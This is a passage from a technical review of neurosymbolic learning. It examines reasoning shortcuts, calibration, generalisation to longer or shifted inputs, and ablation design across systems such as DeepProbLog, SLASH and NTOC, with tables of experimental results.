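| Joint, ordinary | 69.3% | 29.7 | 53.6% | 45.0 |
| Joint, spreading | 75.7% | 0.8 | 45.6% | 6.6 |

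Dropping the independence assumption did not fix the overconfidence by itself. With the ordinary loss, the autoregressive model was just as overconfident on XOR as the independent one. It became much better calibrated only with the spreading loss, which made it worse at recognising concepts in the lamp task. The spreading loss did not work for the independent model, whose answer accuracy on XOR fell to 51%. No combination did well on both tasks, so a designer needs to know whether the task has shortcuts before choosing a model and a loss.

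In November 2026, Marra and colleagues replied that independence is a modelling choice, not a limit of the neurosymbolic approach. DeepProbLog starts from independent random choices, but its rules can make concepts depend on a shared cause. In our example, the program could use one coin toss to decide whether to swap 0 and 2 in both images, giving "0 and 2" and "2 and 0" a probability of 0.5 each.

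The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In 2025, van Krieken and colleagues had already acknowledged that languages such as DeepProbLog can represent dependent concepts if the program includes extra random choices. They object that benchmark programs usually don't include these choices. Marra and colleagues accept that the results apply to any model that treats its concepts as independent. Most systems in practical use do this, so they have the problem even though the approach as a whole can avoid it.

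### Making a system aware of the ambiguity

A system that can't identify the right reading can at least indicate its uncertainty to the user. BEARS (2024) trains several networks and encourages differences in their concept predictions. If one network learns (0, 1, 2) and another learns (2, 1, 0), averaging their probabilities for whole pairs gives the even split that a single network with independent concepts can't represent. Neurosymbolic diffusion models (2025) instead predict the concepts over several steps, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones.

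*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) compared these methods with its own simpler one, *orbit-averaging*. Each image showed a digit from 0 to 5, and the label gave only the digit's group (0, 1–2 or 3–5). Orbit-averaging averages a trained network's probabilities over all the ways of renaming digits that leave the labels unchanged. If the network gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.1, both become 0.5. The calibration error in the table covers only the digits from 1 to 5 and runs from 0 to 1.

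| Method | Networks | Training passes | Right labels | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.588 |
| Orbit-averaging | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.013 |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 0.049 |
| Diffusion model, longer training | 1 | 40 | 99.7% | 0.021 |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 99.7% | 0.102 |
| BEARS, stronger push to disagree | 5 | 20 | 67.8% | 0.185 |

All three methods greatly reduced overconfidence, but pushing the BEARS networks too hard to disagree ruined their answers. Orbit-averaging had an advantage because the researchers specified which digits were interchangeable, while BEARS and the diffusion model had to learn this during training. The ordinary network's large error is relevant to the dispute over independence, because the network became overconfident even though each image contains only one digit and there are no separate concepts to treat as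 independent. The winner-take-all effect may therefore be enough to cause overconfidence.

None of these methods can find the right reading. Even a perfectly calibrated system would have to guess between 1 and 2, and would be right about half the time.

### Labels and prototypes

Finding the correct meaning of the concepts requires more information, but a few concept labels can be enough, as in the coin experiment by Manhaeve and colleagues. Andolfi and Giunchiglia used *prototypes* to make each label more useful.

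Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. The prototype of a concept is the average position of its labelled examples. For a new image, the system measures the squared distance to each prototype and applies a softmax to the negatives of these distances. With squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 to the prototypes for 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. An ordinary network can satisfy the rules by calling an unlabelled 0 a 2, even if it classifies a labelled 0 correctly. With prototypes, the network would also have to place that image away from the labelled 0 it resembles, which makes the mistake harder to learn.

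Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared prototypes with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, using DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, a system that works with degrees of truth. The table gives the concept F1. The entropy term rewards the network for using many different digits, and reconstruction requires it to keep enough information to redraw the image.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
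|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Reconstruction | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Entropy term | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Labels for every 4 and 9, entropy term | 96% | 31% | 98% |
| All three | 98% | 35% | 95% |
| One label per digit, pretraining | 55% | 42% | 39% |
| One label per digit, prototypes | 96% | 98% | 95% |

With one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96%. The pretrained networks had the same ten labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, and did much worse. So the labels alone don't explain the gain on this task.

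Labelling every 4 and 9 gives the puzzle of He and Li a unique solution, because the eight sums then determine all the other digits. DeepProbLog still scored only 1% with these labels, so a unique solution evidently doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Adding the entropy term, which discourages collapse, raised the score to 96%.

On Kand-Logic, a task with coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 25% to 94%. Pretraining with the same labels reached 91%, so nearly all of the improvement here came from the labels rather than the prototypes. Every concept also needed its own example: the score fell to 65% when one concept had none and to 42% when two had none.

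*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses a single labelled example per concept to choose between interpretations that fit the answers equally well. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reports fewer shortcuts on variants of MNIST when each network output corresponds to exactly one logical symbol.

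Prototypes helped much less on real driving scenes. For BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images with 21 concepts each. DeepProbLog's collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network was using more of the concepts, but it still got most of them wrong. Its concept F1 rose only from 8% to 16%, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

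## Testing on data unlike the training data

Wrong concepts can go unnoticed as long as the test data resemble the training data. When the test data differ, accuracy depends heavily on how they differ. DeepProbLog learned to sort lists of 64 numbers after training only on lists of two, but SLASH had trouble with red squares because every red object in its training images was a triangle or a circle.

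### New colours for familiar shapes

Skryagin and colleagues ran the test with the red squares in 2021. They used SLASH Attention, a version of SLASH that lists the objects in an image along with their colour, shade, shape and size. It works in three steps:

1. A neural encoder turns the image into four *slots*, each a list of 32 numbers. The slots compete for parts of the image, so each tends to describe a single object or the background.
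2. Four probabilistic circuits read each slot, one for each attribute. Every circuit can also answer "background", in case the slot is empty.
3. The rules match slots to objects one to one, and give each object the colour, shade, shape and size of its slot.

Suppose the circuits give a slot probabilities of 0.9 for red, 0.8 for circle, 0.95 for bright and 0.9 for small. The probability that the slot shows a small, bright red circle is the product of these, about 0.62. If the training label lists such an object, training raises this probability. The number of ways to match objects to slots grows from 24 with four of each to about 3.6 million with ten of each. Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues therefore use a standard matching algorithm to choose one assignment, which they add to the program (*Scalable Neural-Probabilistic ASP*).

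The baseline had the same encoder but no logic program, and a single small neural network predicted all the attributes. In the training images, squares were grey, blue, brown or yellow, triangles were red, green, magenta or cyan, and circles could have any colour. The second test set swapped the colours of the squares and triangles. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a model finds the objects and their attributes.

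| | Baseline | SLASH Attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs | 90.37 | 96.85 | 6.48 |
| New pairs | 27.15 | 40.58 | 13.43 |
| Fall | 63.22 | 56.27 | 6.95 |

SLASH Attention led the baseline by 13.4 points on the new pairs, but it already led by 6.5 points on the familiar ones, so only the remaining lead of roughly seven points can count as better generalisation. Both systems lost most of their score on the new pairs. SLASH Attention's score fell by 56 points, much more than its lead over the baseline.

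In the training images, colour reveals the shape of every object that isn't a circle, so a model can learn to recognise circles and infer the other shapes from their colour. It would classify shapes perfectly on the familiar colour-shape pairs but get every square and triangle wrong on the new ones. SLASH's rules don't prevent this. They treat colour and shape as separate attributes, but the shape circuit receives the same 32 numbers as the colour circuit and can use any information about colour in them. Labelling an object "red triangle" satisfies the rules just as well as labelling it "red square". Training the shape circuit on grey images, or randomly recolouring the objects, would address the problem more directly than adding another rule.

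*Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) reports a much better result on new combinations. Its system, DeepObjectLog, also has to find the objects in an image, but it learns from labels for the whole image. On one task, it correctly answered 90% of questions about unseen combinations, more than neural baselines with and without separate slots for objects. It also estimates whether each slot contains an object, so the same rule works for different numbers of objects. It performed better than neural baselines on images with numbers of objects not seen in training.

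The 90% and SLASH's 41 come from different tasks and measures, so they aren't directly comparable. The kind of combination probably matters too. DeepObjectLog was tested on new combinations of familiar objects, which an encoder can separate because they occupy different parts of the image. A square and its colour occupy the same part, so an encoder can't separate them by location.

### Longer numbers and more disks

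MNIST addition avoids this difficulty because each digit is a separate image. In 2019, a DeepProbLog network trained only on single-digit sums got 93.4% of two-digit sums right. A network trained on two-digit sums got 95.2%, but the difference was not significant. Accuracy on single-digit sums was 97.2%. Two-digit sums contain twice as many images, so the expected accuracy is about 0.972², or 94.5%. The longer numbers seem to have caused hardly any errors beyond those from misreading the extra digits.

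DeepProbLog's sorting experiment from the same year involved no perception, because the numbers were given as symbols. The program followed bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers, but a network had to learn when to swap them. After training on lists of two numbers, the system correctly sorted all the test lists of 64 numbers.

These programs came with most of their rules already written. Liu and colleagues tested whether a system can generalise with rules it has learned. Their system, NTOC, starts with a logical circuit that permits every possible world. It repeatedly splits a branch according to the value of one concept and removes worlds that the training data make unlikely. Between these steps, it trains the network using the rules found so far. For addition, an extra variable that passes from column to column can serve as the carry.

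All the models were trained on three-digit numbers. The neural baselines were an LSTM, which processes a sequence one step at a time, and a DNC, a neural network with an external memory. DeepProbLog received the correct rule for addition. The table gives the share of sums each model got completely right on new digit images. The last column gives the accuracy per image that would produce these scores if errors were independent. Adding two five-digit numbers involves ten images, so the accuracy per image is the tenth root of the score.

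| Model | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | Implied accuracy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule supplied | 89.7% | 80.9% | out of time | 98.9% |
| NTOC, rule learned | 91.2% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 99.1% |
| DNC | 87.6% | 74.8% | 57.1% | 98.6–98.7% |
| LSTM | 81.6% | 61.1% | 35.1% | 98.0%, falling to 97.4% |

NTOC's lead over the DNC grows from under four points to more than eleven because longer numbers offer more chances to make an error. The DNC's error rate per image, shown in the last column, hardly changes with length. It is about 1.4%, roughly one and a half times NTOC's. Only the LSTM gets worse at each step as the numbers get longer.

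The DNC could do this well because Liu and colleagues gave every model some knowledge about the task. They fed in the digits column by column, starting with the ones, so a model only had to learn one step and repeat it. A network that takes in the whole sum at once would not have this help. The experiment therefore measures what logical rules add to a neural model that already has a suitable structure.

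To find the source of the errors, Liu and colleagues also built long numbers from the training images. With these images, NTOC's accuracy on 20-digit numbers rose from 68.6% to 91.9%, which implies that its error rate per image fell from about 0.9% to 0.2%. Unfamiliar handwriting therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of its errors. DeepProbLog had the correct rule but did slightly worse than NTOC, so it must have read the digits less accurately. Liu and colleagues' description of DeepProbLog as a loose upper limit on performance doesn't hold for this task.

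They also tested the models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Images of digits represented the disks, and the models had to predict the best moves. The useful information is how the top disks rank by size, however many lie underneath. In one test, the models were trained with five disks and tested with seven or nine. Another test increased the length of the move sequences from three to five, and a third combined both changes.

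| Model | More disks | Longer sequences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rules supplied | 89.0% | 96.7% | 88.4% |
| NTOC, rules learned | 86.1% | 94.8% | 84.3% |
| DNC | 66.7% | 94.6% | 65.4% |
| LSTM | 79.3% | 91.1% | 73.6% |

The DNC matched NTOC on longer sequences but was 19 points behind with more disks. Longer sequences repeat the kind of step found in training, whereas extra disks change the input at every step. A model that has learned to rely on the lower disks will then be tested on stacks that were not in its training data. NTOC had to reduce each picture to a few size comparisons, which makes relying on the lower disks less useful.

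A neural model can also have some of this structure built in without explicit rules. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) describes a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whose design makes the names of logical symbols irrelevant. The researchers trained it on formulas with up to 35 elements and five symbols, then tested it on formulas with up to 50 elements and ten symbols. It clearly beat all the baselines on propositional logic, even one trained with the full vocabulary, but all the methods had similar accuracy on formulas about time.

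Neural solvers without symbolic help can do badly on harder puzzles. According to *Position*, several neural solvers that are almost perfect on familiar puzzles get much worse when the mix of difficulty levels changes. Even when a solver generates many answers and takes a vote, some results still break the rules. NeurASP used its network only to recognise digits and a symbolic solver to produce the answers, so its answers never broke a rule. But if the network misreads a clue, the solver may return a legal solution to the wrong puzzle.

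### How reading errors accumulate

Even with a perfect rule, a network that reads 99% of digits correctly has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of reading 20 digits correctly, if errors are independent. Adding two 20-digit numbers requires reading 40 images, which lowers the chance to 67%. For a 90% chance of reading all 40 correctly, the network would need about 99.74% accuracy per digit.

| Accuracy per digit | 2 images | 20 images | 40 images |
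|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 81.8% | 66.9% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 35.8% | 12.9% |

The effect of a change in appearance also depends on the length of the numbers. Suppose blurring the images reduces the accuracy per digit from 99% to 95%. Accuracy then falls by about eight percentage points on single-digit sums and by 54 on 20-digit sums. A system that seems to tolerate blur in a test with short numbers may therefore be useless with long ones, even with the same network and rules.

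The calculation slightly underestimates accuracy on sums, because two misread digits in the same column can cancel out. It also underestimates accuracy if errors cluster in a few examples, such as those in one person's messy handwriting.

### Longer questions about photographs

Rules can also lose their advantage when they require too much computation. SAME, the version of SLASH that drops improbable values, fell behind Scallop on long questions about photographs. The questions, from the VQAR dataset, are logical queries with two to six clauses. A short one asks for the object used to control traffic. The network has to recognise a traffic light, and a separate collection of facts supplies its purpose.

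Longer questions are a structural shift for systems trained only on two-clause questions. Skryagin and colleagues also trained both systems on 50,000 questions of all lengths, which removes that shift. The table shows recall, the share of correct objects each system found.

| Clauses in test question | Scallop, trained on two clauses | SAME, trained on two clauses | Scallop, trained on all lengths | SAME, trained on all lengths |
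|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.5% | 77.8% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 76.5% | 73.8% | 82.0% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 77.0% | 67.4% | 80.9% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 79.3% | 68.9% | 83.8% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 77.0% | 64.9% | 82.6% | 63.2% |

After training on two-clause questions, Scallop kept a recall near 77% at every question length, while SAME fell from 78% to 65% as questions grew longer. When SAME was trained on six-clause questions, its recall on questions of that length was slightly lower still, at 63%. Unfamiliarity with longer questions therefore can't be the main reason for the fall, so the fall doesn't show that SLASH generalises poorly to them.

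More likely, accuracy fell because SLASH had to cut short its search for solutions on long questions. A designer who sees accuracy fall on larger problems should therefore check whether it still falls after training on them too. If it does, more varied training data probably won't help much.

### Reading a year without knowing where it is

The tests so far involve concepts with discrete values, such as digits or colours. De Smet, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains*, extend DeepProbLog to continuous quantities such as temperature and position. In one experiment, their system, DeepSeaProbLog, had to find and read a four-digit year in an image, using training labels that gave the year but not its location.

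A network predicts a probability distribution for the position of each digit, and the program requires the four positions to be in the right order. For example, if the first digit's position is normally distributed around 10 and the second's around 14, both with a standard deviation of 3, the first is to the left of the second with probability 0.83. DeepSeaProbLog estimates such probabilities by drawing samples. Each comparison is either true or false, which provides no useful gradient for training, so the system replaces the jump between the two values with a smooth curve that can become steeper during training.

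Neither the years in the test images nor the individual handwritten digits appeared in training. The baselines were a neural model with the same four position distributions but no rule about order, and Logic Tensor Networks, which could only compare the average positions (10 and 14 in the example). The table gives the share of years for which all four digits were right, with the standard error over ten runs. Overlap measures how well the predicted boxes around the digits match the true ones.

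| Method | Years correct | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeaProbLog | 93.8 ± 0.6% | 17.7% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 76.5 ± 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Neural baseline | 54.7 ± 14.3% | 6.3% |

The standard errors suggest that the neural baseline averaged only 55% on unfamiliar data because some runs failed, whereas De Smet and colleagues conclude that it struggles to generalise. With ten runs, a standard error of 14.3 points means a standard deviation of about 45 points. Scores between 0 and 100% with that average can hardly vary more, so most runs must have ended either very well or very badly. If the good runs were about as accurate as DeepSeaProbLog, about six in ten succeeded.

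In the other runs, the network had probably never learned to find the digits in the right order, and would have failed on familiar years too. The main comparison includes no scores on familiar years, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy any system lost because of the shift. It is better evidence that the rule makes training reliable.

### Why rules help with structure and not with appearance

Testing on longer numbers doesn't change the images of the individual digits, so the network's probabilities are as good as before and the addition rule still holds. Blurring the images makes those probabilities worse. If the network reads a blurred 3 as an 8 with 99% confidence, the program adds 8 with the same confidence. The addition rule can't reveal the mistake because any two digits have a valid sum.

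Constraints offer some protection when they rule out wrong readings. For example, a network might slightly favour 3 over 8 when reading a blurred Sudoku cell, but if another cell in the same row is clearly a 3, the rules leave only the 8. This works when most of the other cells are still readable. A probabilistic circuit can help with one perceptual shift, missing pixels, by summing them out, but this ability comes from its model of the images, not from the rules.

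Whether a new combination is also a perceptual shift depends on how the system receives its input. DeepProbLog gets one digit per image, so a new combination of digits leaves each image unchanged. SLASH Attention gets a whole scene and describes each object with one list of numbers. A red square is a new combination for the rules, but also a new kind of object for the encoder and the circuits. The colour-shape test was therefore partly a perceptual shift, which partly explains why the rules helped so little.

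*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested larger models called vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They had to apply the same rule while only the appearance of the images changed. Two recent neurosymbolic methods that separate perception from reasoning still showed limited robustness. The paper proposes VLC, in which a vision-language model recognises the concepts and a circuit applies the rule. The circuit removes reasoning errors, but the answers still depend on what the model recognises.

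In LINC, a language model translates a text problem into logical formulas and a theorem prover solves them. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) compared LINC's accuracy on original problems and counterfactually altered versions. Accuracy differed by less than 5% with every language model tested, but by more than 10% for most purely neural methods. Asking the model to reason step by step was also robust with three of the five language models.

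LINC was more stable, but the neural methods generally solved more problems, both original and altered. A system whose accuracy falls from 60% to 58% on shifted data is more robust than one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 78%, but most users would still choose the second. Tests on shifted data should therefore report the accuracy on both kinds of data as well as the difference.

Marra and colleagues point out that the benefits may also depend on whether the supplied rules are valid in the new setting. For example, DeepSeaProbLog's program for years assumes four digits, so it would have to find a fourth digit in an image of the year 987, however well its network could read. The supporting examples that Marra and colleagues give come from structured tasks such as sorting, reasoning about graphs, addition and the Tower of Hanoi.

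### Does an answer inherit the limits of every learned part?

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, September 2026) argues that a system can generalise only if the representation it uses to produce an answer has the same structure as the process that generated the data, so high accuracy on the training data isn't enough.

The simplest example is the function *x*². Many neural networks can only produce graphs made of straight segments. With enough segments, such a network can follow the curve closely between −3 and 3, where it has training data. Beyond 3, it continues along its last segment, roughly the line 6*x* − 9. At *x* = 6 it would predict about 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing as *x* increases. The same type of network can learn the absolute value of *x* and remain correct at any distance from the training data, because that function's graph is made of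 two straight lines.

The criterion allows continuous values, since a sum over possible worlds can give an exact probability such as 0.35. A neural network that rounds its output to "yes" or "no" is still an approximation. The criterion also allows any training method, as long as the system uses an exact structure when it answers. Rocha and colleagues therefore accept a system that uses gradients to search for a logical program and then runs only the program. They reject Logic Tensor Networks, which still use learned neural predicates to judge each new case.

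One proposed rule for systems with several parts is that an output inherits the limits of every fitted component on its *inference path*. The inference path is the chain of computations that leads to the output, and a component is fitted if training adjusted it to match data. In DeepProbLog, the logical calculation is exact given the digit probabilities, but those probabilities come from a fitted network. Similarly, a probabilistic circuit can sum out a missing pixel exactly, but only according to the distribution it learned.

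In one experiment, models had to predict 1/*r*², where *r* is a point's distance from the centre. One model calculated *r* exactly and used neural networks for the rest. When the test points lay in new directions, its error barely changed (from 0.049 to 0.046), because direction doesn't affect *r*. Calculating *r* exactly didn't help at new distances, where the model's error was 4.88, about twice that of an ordinary neural model (2.42).

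The results on digits fit this account well. NTOC's learned rules still worked on 20-digit numbers, and most of its errors came from the network that reads the images. Every answer from SLASH Attention depends on a fitted encoder and fitted circuits, so the criterion correctly implies that its logic program won't guarantee success on new colour-shape pairs.

DeepProbLog's sorting program shows that the warning can be too broad. A trained network decides on every swap, yet the program made no errors on lists of 64 numbers, because each decision involves only two numbers, however long the list, and the network had learned to compare such pairs. The warning would be more useful if it were limited to components that receive unfamiliar inputs after the shift. Longer lists don't change the inputs of the swap network, but blurred digits change those of the digit classifier, and red squares change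 those of SLASH's shape circuit.

Rocha and colleagues also argue that errors compound when fitted components follow one another. If component *k* adds an error of at most ε*ₖ*, and each later component *j* multiplies incoming errors by at most *Lⱼ*, then

final error ≤ the sum over all *k* of ε*ₖ* × the product of *Lⱼ* for all later components *j*

If ten components each add an error of 0.001 and double any incoming error, the final error is at most about 1.02. If they halve incoming errors instead, it stays below 0.002. The paper's claim that later stages transform an error without removing it is therefore too strong. Choosing the most probable digit also removes small errors, because the choice is the same whether the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 or 0.99. Sudoku constraints can also correct a wrong choice.

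The criterion gives little indication of how much accuracy a system will lose. The DNC and the LSTM both rely on fitted networks for the whole addition, but on 20-digit numbers the DNC was right 57% of the time and the LSTM 35%. The criterion is also hard to disprove. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a theorem and name results that would refute it, such as a fitted model that agrees exactly with a suitable process even on shifts chosen to make it fail. The Transformer in *Names Don't Matter* doesn't meet that standard, but it handled longer formulas much better than its rivals on one of two tasks. Someone choosing between systems may care more about an improvement of that kind than about whether the model is exact.

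## Tracing a gain to its cause

A neurosymbolic system may differ from its purely neural baseline in more than its rules. It may also have more parameters, receive each image separately, train for longer or minimise a different loss, and any of these can raise its score. To find out what the rules contribute, researchers need to compare versions of the system that differ in only one respect.

### Changing one part at a time

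A careful comparison would follow these steps:

1. Give every version the same encoder, the same labels and about the same number of parameters, and spend the same effort on tuning each.
2. Train with the rules and without them.
3. Apply the rules at prediction and leave them out.
4. Replace the probabilistic circuit with a neural classifier of similar size.
5. Replace the loss.
6. Repeat the experiment with deliberately false rules.
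7. Run every version with several random seeds, and report the accuracy on concepts as well as answers, along with the spread between runs.

Steps 2 to 5 can each be turned on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Few researchers have the resources to run them all, but if two steps might affect each other, researchers need to run all four combinations of those two.

Switching off the rules in training is easy if every concept has a label, because the network can learn from those labels directly. If only the answers have labels, something else has to connect concepts to answers. Richards and colleagues replaced the program with two extra neural layers.

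Differences in labels are easy to overlook when the versions being compared are written in different languages. According to Sinha and colleagues, DeepProbLog has one loss for the whole neural part, while DomiKnowS can attach a separate loss and separate labels to each concept. If one system learns addition from sums and the other also gets labels for the digits, the second may score higher because of those extra labels.

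Tuning affects accuracy more than one might expect. In 2023, Skryagin and colleagues ran five languages on MNIST addition, all with the same small network, LeNet5. The share of digits classified correctly ranged from 96.96% for DeepStochLog, a relative of DeepProbLog, to 98.95% for Scallop. All five used the rules of addition, so the two-point spread must come from other differences, such as the inference method and the training settings. SLASH, for example, used a learning rate 50 times as high as DeepProbLog's and 50 times as many examples per step. A gain of one or two points over a neural baseline could have similar causes.

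Random seeds add further uncertainty. Suppose two versions are each run five times, and the accuracy of each has a standard deviation of two points between runs. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance.

The false rules serve as a placebo, testing whether a gain depends on what the real rules say. Sudoku has 27 groups of nine cells that must not repeat a digit: nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks. A false version would use 27 random groups. If a training penalty based on random groups helped as much as the real one, the benefit would have to come from the penalty itself and not from knowledge of Sudoku. The test is of little use for rules enforced at prediction, because almost every legal board would break the false rules, so a system forced to obey them would almost always fail.

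Karanam and colleagues came close to this control in an earlier experiment. They randomised up to 40% of a constraint, and their circuit's score barely changed. Randomising all of it would show how much of the original gain came from the knowledge in the constraint.

Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, trained a variant of Logic Tensor Networks with different objectives and tested it on new objects, unseen relations and more complex combinations of rules. The version trained only to recognise symbols failed to generalise, while the one trained jointly on recognition and multi-step reasoning did well on all the tests. This is good evidence that the reasoning objective matters, but that objective also adds a training signal, which could account for some of the gain. Training a third version to reason with false rules would help to separate the effect of learning to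 reason from that of the extra signal.

### Reading Sudoku boards

Skryagin and colleagues repeated the Sudoku experiment of Yang and colleagues with SLASH, so the effect of training can be compared with the effect of rules at prediction. The network takes a picture of a partly filled board and labels each of the 81 cells with a digit or "empty". A board counts as correct only if every cell is right.

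The table shows the percentage of boards read correctly by the network alone, after a solver corrects its readings with the row, column and block rules, and after also requiring that the board have a solution.

| Training boards | NeurASP, network alone | NeurASP, three rules | NeurASP, rules and solution | SLASH, network alone | SLASH, three rules | SLASH, rules and solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
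| 15 | 15 | 49 | 71 | 38 | 59 | 68 |
| 17 | 31 | 62 | 80 | 84 | 93 | 96 |
| 19 | 72 | 90 | 95 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| 21 | 85 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| 23 | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 17 training boards, the rules raised NeurASP's accuracy from 31% to 62%, and adding the requirement that a solution exist raised it to 80%. The network was the same throughout, so the whole 49-point gain came from applying rules at prediction.

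SLASH's network read 84% of boards correctly before any correction, an improvement that Skryagin and colleagues credit to end-to-end training. The Sudoku rules can't have contributed much to it, because every cell in the training boards was labelled. Unlike the sums in MNIST addition, these labels specified a single reading of each board, and that reading already obeyed the rules.

The 53-point lead of SLASH's network must therefore come mainly from other differences in training, possibly its length or the loss. Skryagin and colleagues allowed SLASH's network 3,000 passes through the training boards but do not say how many NeurASP's network had. When only one reading is possible and the correct value of a cell has probability *p*, SLASH's loss weights the logarithm of that probability by 1/*p* and the logarithm of each wrong value's probability by −1/*p*. If *p* is 0.5, the weights are 2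 and −2, whereas ordinary classification training would use 1 and 0. Training the same network on the same boards for 3,000 passes with the ordinary loss would separate these explanations.

A small improvement in accuracy on single cells can also produce a large lead on whole boards. If errors are independent, reading 31% of boards correctly requires about 98.6% accuracy per cell, and reading 84% correctly requires about 99.8%.

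The gain we attribute to the rules depends on the order in which we add the improvements. Accuracy rose by 65 points, from 31% with NeurASP's network alone to 96% with the complete SLASH system. If we add the rules first, they contribute 49 points and SLASH's training adds another 16. If we change the training first, it contributes 53 points and the rules add only 12. Both calculations are correct. They differ because many of the boards that the rules could repair are ones that a better-trained network already reads correctly.

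The share of misread boards that the rules repaired is more informative. NeurASP's network misread 69% of boards, and the rules repaired 49 of those 69 percentage points, or 71%. SLASH's network misread 16%, and the rules repaired 12 of those 16 points, or 75%. The rules were about equally effective in both systems, but SLASH's network misread fewer boards, so there were fewer to repair.

More data would have had a similar effect. NeurASP's network alone improved from 31% to 72% with two more training boards and to 85% with four more. SLASH's training therefore helped about as much as four extra boards, and applying the rules at prediction helped about as much as three. With so few boards, the results may also depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose, and the table doesn't include the spread between runs.

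With 15 boards, SLASH had the better network (38% against 15%) but the lower final score (68% against 71%). NeurASP gave its solver all ten values for each of the 81 cells, 810 in total, while SLASH kept only about 99. If SLASH's network confidently misread a cell, pruning may have removed the right digit before the solver could use it. Running SLASH's network without pruning would test this explanation.

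### SLASH Attention on ordinary test images

The gains are harder to explain for SLASH Attention, which lists the objects in an image and their attributes. The table shows its average precision on images with the same kinds of object as in training. ShapeWorld4 images contain up to four flat coloured shapes, and CLEVR images contain up to ten three-dimensional objects. The baseline has the same design as in the test with new colour-shape pairs, and SAME is the pruning method.

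| Dataset and year | Baseline | SLASH Attention | SLASH Attention with SAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeWorld4, 2021 | 90.24 | 95.58 | not tested |
| ShapeWorld4, 2023 | 85.25 | 94.98 | 95.21 |
| CLEVR, 2023 | 90.21 | 93.47 | 92.50 |

On ShapeWorld4, SLASH Attention's lead over the baseline grew from 5.3 points in 2021 to 9.7 in 2023, although its own score fell slightly. The lead grew because the baseline lost five points, far more than chance would explain, since its standard deviation between runs in 2021 was only 0.93. The 2023 paper gives no reason for the drop. Anyone who saw only the later result would think the system's advantage was almost twice as large as the 2021 result indicated.

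Skryagin and colleagues describe the logical constraints as the key difference between the two systems, but their appendix lists several others:

- The baseline predicts all the attributes with one small network. SLASH Attention has a separate module for each attribute and many more parameters in total.
- These modules are probabilistic circuits, not neural networks.
- The circuits used a learning rate of 0.01, while the baseline used 0.0004 throughout.
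- The baseline has one output for whether a slot contains an object. In SLASH Attention, every attribute can take the value "background" instead.
- The baseline matches its predictions to the objects and minimises the total mismatch. SLASH Attention uses SLASH's own loss.

SLASH Attention also got much more computing time. Both systems trained for about a thousand epochs, but on ShapeWorld4 the baseline finished in 2 hours 36 minutes, while SLASH Attention took almost 28 hours. Even without logical reasoning, its forward and backward passes took longer than the baseline's whole training. SLASH Attention reached the baseline's final score in fewer epochs, but it might not have done so in fewer hours.

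The logic program also contains less knowledge than one might think. Its main rule matches slots to objects one to one, which the baseline's loss already does. Once the matching is fixed, training only has to raise the product of the four attribute probabilities. For the small, bright red circle in the earlier example, the negative logarithm of this product is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.05 + 0.11, or about 0.49. Four ordinary classifiers trained on the same labels would minimise the same sum without a logic program.

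The systems do differ in one piece of knowledge, which is that an object has only one value for each attribute, such as colour. On ShapeWorld4, the baseline gives every attribute value its own score between 0 and 1, so it can label an object both red and green. Each circuit in SLASH Attention has to divide its probability between the possible colours. But a neural network with a separate softmax for each attribute could learn under the same restriction.

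The most important missing experiment is a run of SLASH Attention with the same four circuits but without the program. If it scored about 95 on ShapeWorld4, none of the gain would come from the program. A second run would keep the program and replace the circuits with four small neural classifiers, to measure what the circuits contribute. Without these two runs, the results show that the full system beats the baseline on ShapeWorld4 and on new colour-shape pairs, but not that logical knowledge is the reason.

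The circuit's lower accuracy on MNIST addition may be a poor guide to how circuits affect SLASH Attention, because that circuit had to model 784 pixels, while those in SLASH Attention model only 32 features. The pruning method is the only part of SLASH Attention that the researchers switched on and off by itself. On CLEVR, pruning lowered the score by about one point, almost a third of SLASH Attention's lead over the baseline.

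### A pretrained model as the baseline

In all these comparisons, the neural network learned its task from scratch. A *foundation model* has already learned from an enormous amount of text and images, and users can give it new tasks through written instructions. It may recognise digits or shapes without further training.

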